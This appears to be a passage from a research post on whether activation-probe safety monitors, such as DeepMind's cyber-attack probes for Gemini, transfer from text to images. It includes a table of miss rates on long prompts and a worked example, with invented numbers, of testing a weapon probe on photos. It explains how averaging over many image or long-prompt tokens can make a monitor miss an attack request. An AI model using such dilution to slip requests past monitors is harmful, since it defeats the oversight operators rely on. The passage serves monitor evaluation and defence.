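Transfer to images matters for monitors because harmful requests can arrive as photographs or screenshots. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyber-attack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, work that informed the monitors Google now runs. The nine test sets include long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, but none is described as containing images, so the published error rates don't show how often the probes would miss an attack request in a screenshot. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real-world datasets unlike the probes' training data, but that figure doesn't measure transfer to images either.

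The results for long text are still a reason for caution. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes below only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Harmless short prompts flagged (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
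| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| Selected probe (attention within short windows) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack because a few harmful sentences vanish in the average over a huge prompt. A picture could do the same to a short request. Suppose that 40 words have an average score of 2, well above a threshold of 0, and that 256 image tokens score −1 on average whatever they show. The prompt's score is then

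(40 × 2 − 256 × 1) / 296 ≈ −0.6

and the monitor misses the attack, even though it would have caught the words alone. A monitor that uses the highest score has the opposite weakness, since every image token is another chance for a false alarm. Both failures can occur even if the probe's direction works perfectly on images.

### Checking a text-derived direction on images

Testing whether a text-derived direction works on images takes fairly little effort. The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer has a linear probe that detects requests about weapons in text and flags scores above 0, the average score of its training texts. The developer wants it to flag photographs of weapons sent to a vision-language model built on the same text model. They read the activation at the last token of a fixed prompt, because the probe was trained on last-token activations.

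1. **Collect a small labelled set.** The developer gathers 200 photographs, half with a weapon and half without, matched so that a hunter with a rifle has a counterpart with binoculars. They use 100 for setting up and keep 100 for testing, 50 of each kind.
2. **Report ranking and accuracy separately.** The test photographs with weapons score 3.4 on average and the others 2.0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The probe flags all 50 weapons and 49 of the 50 harmless pictures, so its accuracy is 51%. Its AUROC is 0.84. The direction is useful and the threshold is wrong.
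3. **Re-centre.** The average score on the set-up photographs is 2.7. The developer subtracts it to remove the shift between text and images. The probe now flags 38 of the 50 weapons and 12 of the harmless pictures, for an accuracy of 76%. The AUROC is still 0.84.
4. **Compare with a same-modality baseline.** A probe trained on the 100 set-up photographs has an AUROC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 82%. Chance is 0.5, so the text probe keeps 0.34/0.40, or 85%, of the baseline's advantage. With 50 pictures of each kind, the standard error of the 0.84 is about 0.04, so the two probes may be equally good.
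5. **Compare with random vectors.** The developer scores the test pictures along 100 random directions, and 95 of them give AUROCs between 0.35 and 0.66. The range is wide because a few strong patterns, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes, affect many directions at once. A text probe for weather scores 0.57. The weapon probe is clearly better than either control. For a steering vector, the developer would need the full random-vector control that Gan and colleagues omitted.
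6. **Test each concept by itself.** The same steps give an AUROC of 0.79 for illegal drugs and 0.53 for screenshots of malicious code. The average over the three concepts, 0.72, would suggest a mediocre monitor for everything. In fact, two probes transfer and one doesn't work at all, much as left/right failed in Zeng and colleagues' experiments while colour succeeded.

The weapon probe isn't ready to raise alarms, although it has passed every test. Half of the set-up photographs showed weapons, but the share in real uploads might be 1%. Re-centring on real uploads would put the threshold at about 2.0, the average score for harmless pictures, and flag half of them. The developer has to choose a threshold by its false-alarm rate instead. If the scores follow a bell curve, flagging only 1% of harmless pictures requires a threshold of about 4.3. In 10,000 uploads, the probe would then catch 18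 of the 100 weapon pictures and raise 99 false alarms.

The probe trained on photographs would catch only about 30% at the same false-alarm rate, so most of the problem doesn't come from transfer. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues more generally that even a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may not identify malicious content. The developer would also need far more harmless pictures to check the threshold, since a 1% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms in 1,000 pictures and usually none in 50.

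A looser threshold makes the probe more useful as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues passed the roughly 8% of prompts on which their probe was uncertain to a language model, and got lower error than with either classifier alone. Here, a threshold of about 3.3 would send the second classifier 10% of the harmless pictures but only 55% of the weapon pictures.
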